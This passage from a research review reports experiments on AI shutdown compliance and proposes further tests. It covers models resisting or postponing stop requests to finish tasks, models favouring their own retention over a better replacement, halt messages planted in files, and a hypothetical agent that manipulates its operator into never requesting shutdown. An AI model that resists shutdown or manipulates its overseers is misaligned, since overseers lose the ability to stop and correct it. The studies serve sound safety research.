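| Also told that it will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the request comes after the task is finished | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the last three conditions, in 500 runs each. The true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% where there were no failures in 1,000 runs, and as high as about 0.6% where there were none in 500. The third condition changed both the priority of shutdown and the explanation of how to comply, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

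Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the models were trying to finish the task and did not know which instruction took priority. Gemini's written reasoning supports this. In 89% of the runs where it failed to comply despite the advance instruction, its reasoning expressed uncertainty about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. One of the researchers compared the situation to an escape room, where a player told that taking a key will end the game may assume that the warning is part of the puzzle.

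Readers disputed this in the comments. One thought the original instruction was clear enough, since a student told to hand over the pen if asked would not hide it to finish a quiz. Another argued that an agent that resists shutdown to finish its task is behaving as the theory predicts, and that an explicit order may outweigh this reason without removing it. The investigators replied that they had found no evidence of a wish to survive that carries over between tasks, and that a goal supplied in a prompt is easier to control than one acquired in training.

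The two sides disagree more about what counts as resistance than about the models. The chess robot hides its button without any wish to survive. The first and last rows of the table suggest that a task can give a model a reason to avoid shutdown, but the experiment gives little reason to think that the models value their own survival. Rajamanoharan and Nanda do not claim that their instructions would work elsewhere. When they tried the original researchers' clarified instructions in their own version of the task, those instructions worked less well than the ones they had written.

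### Requests inserted into recorded work

A single maths task may not be typical of what agents do. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) used records of agents doing other work. It cut each record off at some point, inserted a request to stop and recorded the model's response. It used 50 records each from SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (real developers' sessions with coding agents). With seven models, six wordings of the request and ten insertion points, this made 63,000 planned tests.

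The model could stop, postpone, refuse or ask for a check of the request's digital signature to confirm that it came from a trusted operator. Models postponed, refused or carried on working in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on Terminal-Bench. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%.

Biyani and colleagues also ran the tests on the first two sets with no signature and no way to check one, and report that non-compliance rose for every model on at least one set. However, they counted replies that neither stopped nor continued the task as non-compliant only in the version without the check. The last two columns below use the same measure for both versions on Terminal-Bench.

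| Model | Non-compliant, check available | Did not stop, check available | Did not stop, no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 26.1% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 28.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 5.9% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 1.2% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 0.6% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 6.1% | 23.0% |

Six of the seven models still stopped more reliably when they could check the request. The seventh, DeepSeek V4 Pro, failed to stop about four times as often when it could check, perhaps because checking made the required reply more complicated and some of its replies were malformed.

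The wording of the shutdown request had a large effect when models could not check it. On Terminal-Bench, they failed to stop in 31.1% of cases when the message said that they had used 95% of their token budget (their allowance of text) and must stop at once, compared with 3.1% when it said that a human overseer had ordered an emergency halt. Fable 5's rates for these two messages were 70% and 4%. Grok 4.6 failed to stop in 34% of cases when the request came from an automatic scheduler, and in at most 6% for any other wording.

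Each of these rates for a single model comes from about 50 responses, so only large differences are meaningful. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate for a plain request to stop on SWE-bench was 18% in one set of 50 responses and 8% in another. Chance alone could produce that gap, but not the gap between 70% and 4%.

A high rate of stopping is not always a good sign. Biyani and colleagues also hid the emergency-halt message in files that the models read while working, where an outsider might have planted it. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Grok 4.6 in 15, while Fable 5 stopped in one and Qwen in none. Some of the reluctance to obey unsigned requests may therefore be sensible caution.

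Caution does not explain every refusal, since 60.8% of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat came after the check had confirmed the request. Models obtained a confirmation in 73.6% of all SWE-chat tests, so the implied rate of non-compliance is about 1.1% after a confirmation and about 2% otherwise. Among the non-compliant SWE-chat responses with a classified reason, 18.5% came from models that agreed to stop but chose the option for postponing, and in 25.8% the model said that its task came first.

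The models in these tests could not carry out further work, and an outside observer might have recognised the tests as artificial. Two other language models rated how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their average scores were 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench. SWE-chat scored 0.79, close to the 0.81 they gave transcripts of real use. These scores do not show whether the tested models recognised the tests as artificial.

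### Sensitivity to wording and sensitivity to payoffs

A model is sensitive to wording if its compliance rate changes when the request is rephrased but the model's payoffs stay the same. It is sensitive to payoffs if the rate changes when they change but the wording stays the same. The error tolerances derived for utility indifference and the off-switch game concern payoffs and beliefs about them. A model with a wide margin between complying and resisting could still misread an unclear request, and a model that responds identically to every phrasing could start to resist as soon as its task became slightly more valuable.

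Most of the experiments above changed the wording, and some changed the payoff as well. A warning about a token budget, for example, also implies that little time is left, and the coding agent Kimi K3 treated it as a reason to hurry. Rajamanoharan and Nanda came closer to changing the payoff alone when they sent the shutdown request after the maths task was finished. Compliance rose from 7% to 100%, but they compared only an unfinished task with a finished one.

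ShutdownMod varied how far the work had progressed, which might affect what a model loses by stopping. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% in the first tenth of the record to 1.2% in the last, and more models wrote that they had nearly finished. On Terminal-Bench, non-compliance fell from 4.0% to 1.9%, largely because fewer models treated the request as suspicious. Progress therefore changes both how credible a request seems and what remains to be gained, and the experiment can't separate these effects.

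In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models whether a company should replace its AI system with a candidate that scored higher on standard tests, by varying amounts of up to 5 percentage points. Each model answered 1,000 scenarios twice, once as the current system and once as the candidate. Most models changed their answers to favour their assigned role in more than 40% of scenarios. The rate was 61.3% for GPT-5.2 and 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

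This bias became less common as the candidate's lead grew. Changing the prompt's wording also affected the rate, even when the range of leads stayed the same. The version of Qwen3-30B without extended reasoning showed the bias in 76.6% of scenarios. The rate fell to 67.9% when the prompt described the candidate as a fine-tuned version of the current system, and to 32.1% when it told the model to accept replacement.

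However, Migliarini and colleagues varied the company's payoff, not the payoff from the model's own unfinished work. When the replacement is only slightly better, it is also more reasonable to argue that switching isn't worth the trouble, and a model playing neither system often preferred to keep the old one in such cases. The models were advising on an imagined replacement, so their answers may not predict what they would do when somebody interrupts a real task.

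A direct test would hold the request fixed and vary the value of the unfinished task in small steps. The maths task could be adapted for this. The model would earn one point for each problem it solved, and the same signed request would arrive with 0, 1, 2 or more problems left. Let $x$ be the number of points that the model would lose by shutting down. The researchers could then fit the curve that described the noisily rational human in the off-switch game, shifted by a threshold $t$:

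$$\Pr(\text{resist}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(x-t)/\beta}}.$$

Here $t$ is the loss at which the model resists half the time, and $\beta$ again measures how noisy the choices are. If $t$ is 3 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the model almost never resists a loss of 2 points and almost always resists a loss of 4. If $\beta$ is 1, it resists about 5% of the time at a loss of 0 and 27% of the time at a loss of 2. A model that ignores the points would produce a flat line, which can't be used to estimate a tolerance.

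The number of points is part of the prompt, so the researchers would need to check that a change in the rate did not come merely from a different digit. They could repeat every step with several phrasings of the request and change numbers that do not affect the score, such as the label of the task. They would also need to confirm that points affect the model's choices, by having it choose between two tasks of different value with no shutdown involved. Detecting small effects would require many runs. The researchers would need about 1,100 responses per condition for an 80% chance of distinguishing a 2% rate of resistance from a 4% rate at the 5% significance level.

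Even this experiment would test only what a model does after a request arrives. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking for shutdown would count as fully compliant in their tests. A second experiment would therefore let the model give up points to make a request less likely, as in the scenarios used to test POST training. Researchers could extend those scenarios by raising the gain from interfering in equal steps from zero, keeping the loss fixed, and recording the gain at which each model starts to interfere.
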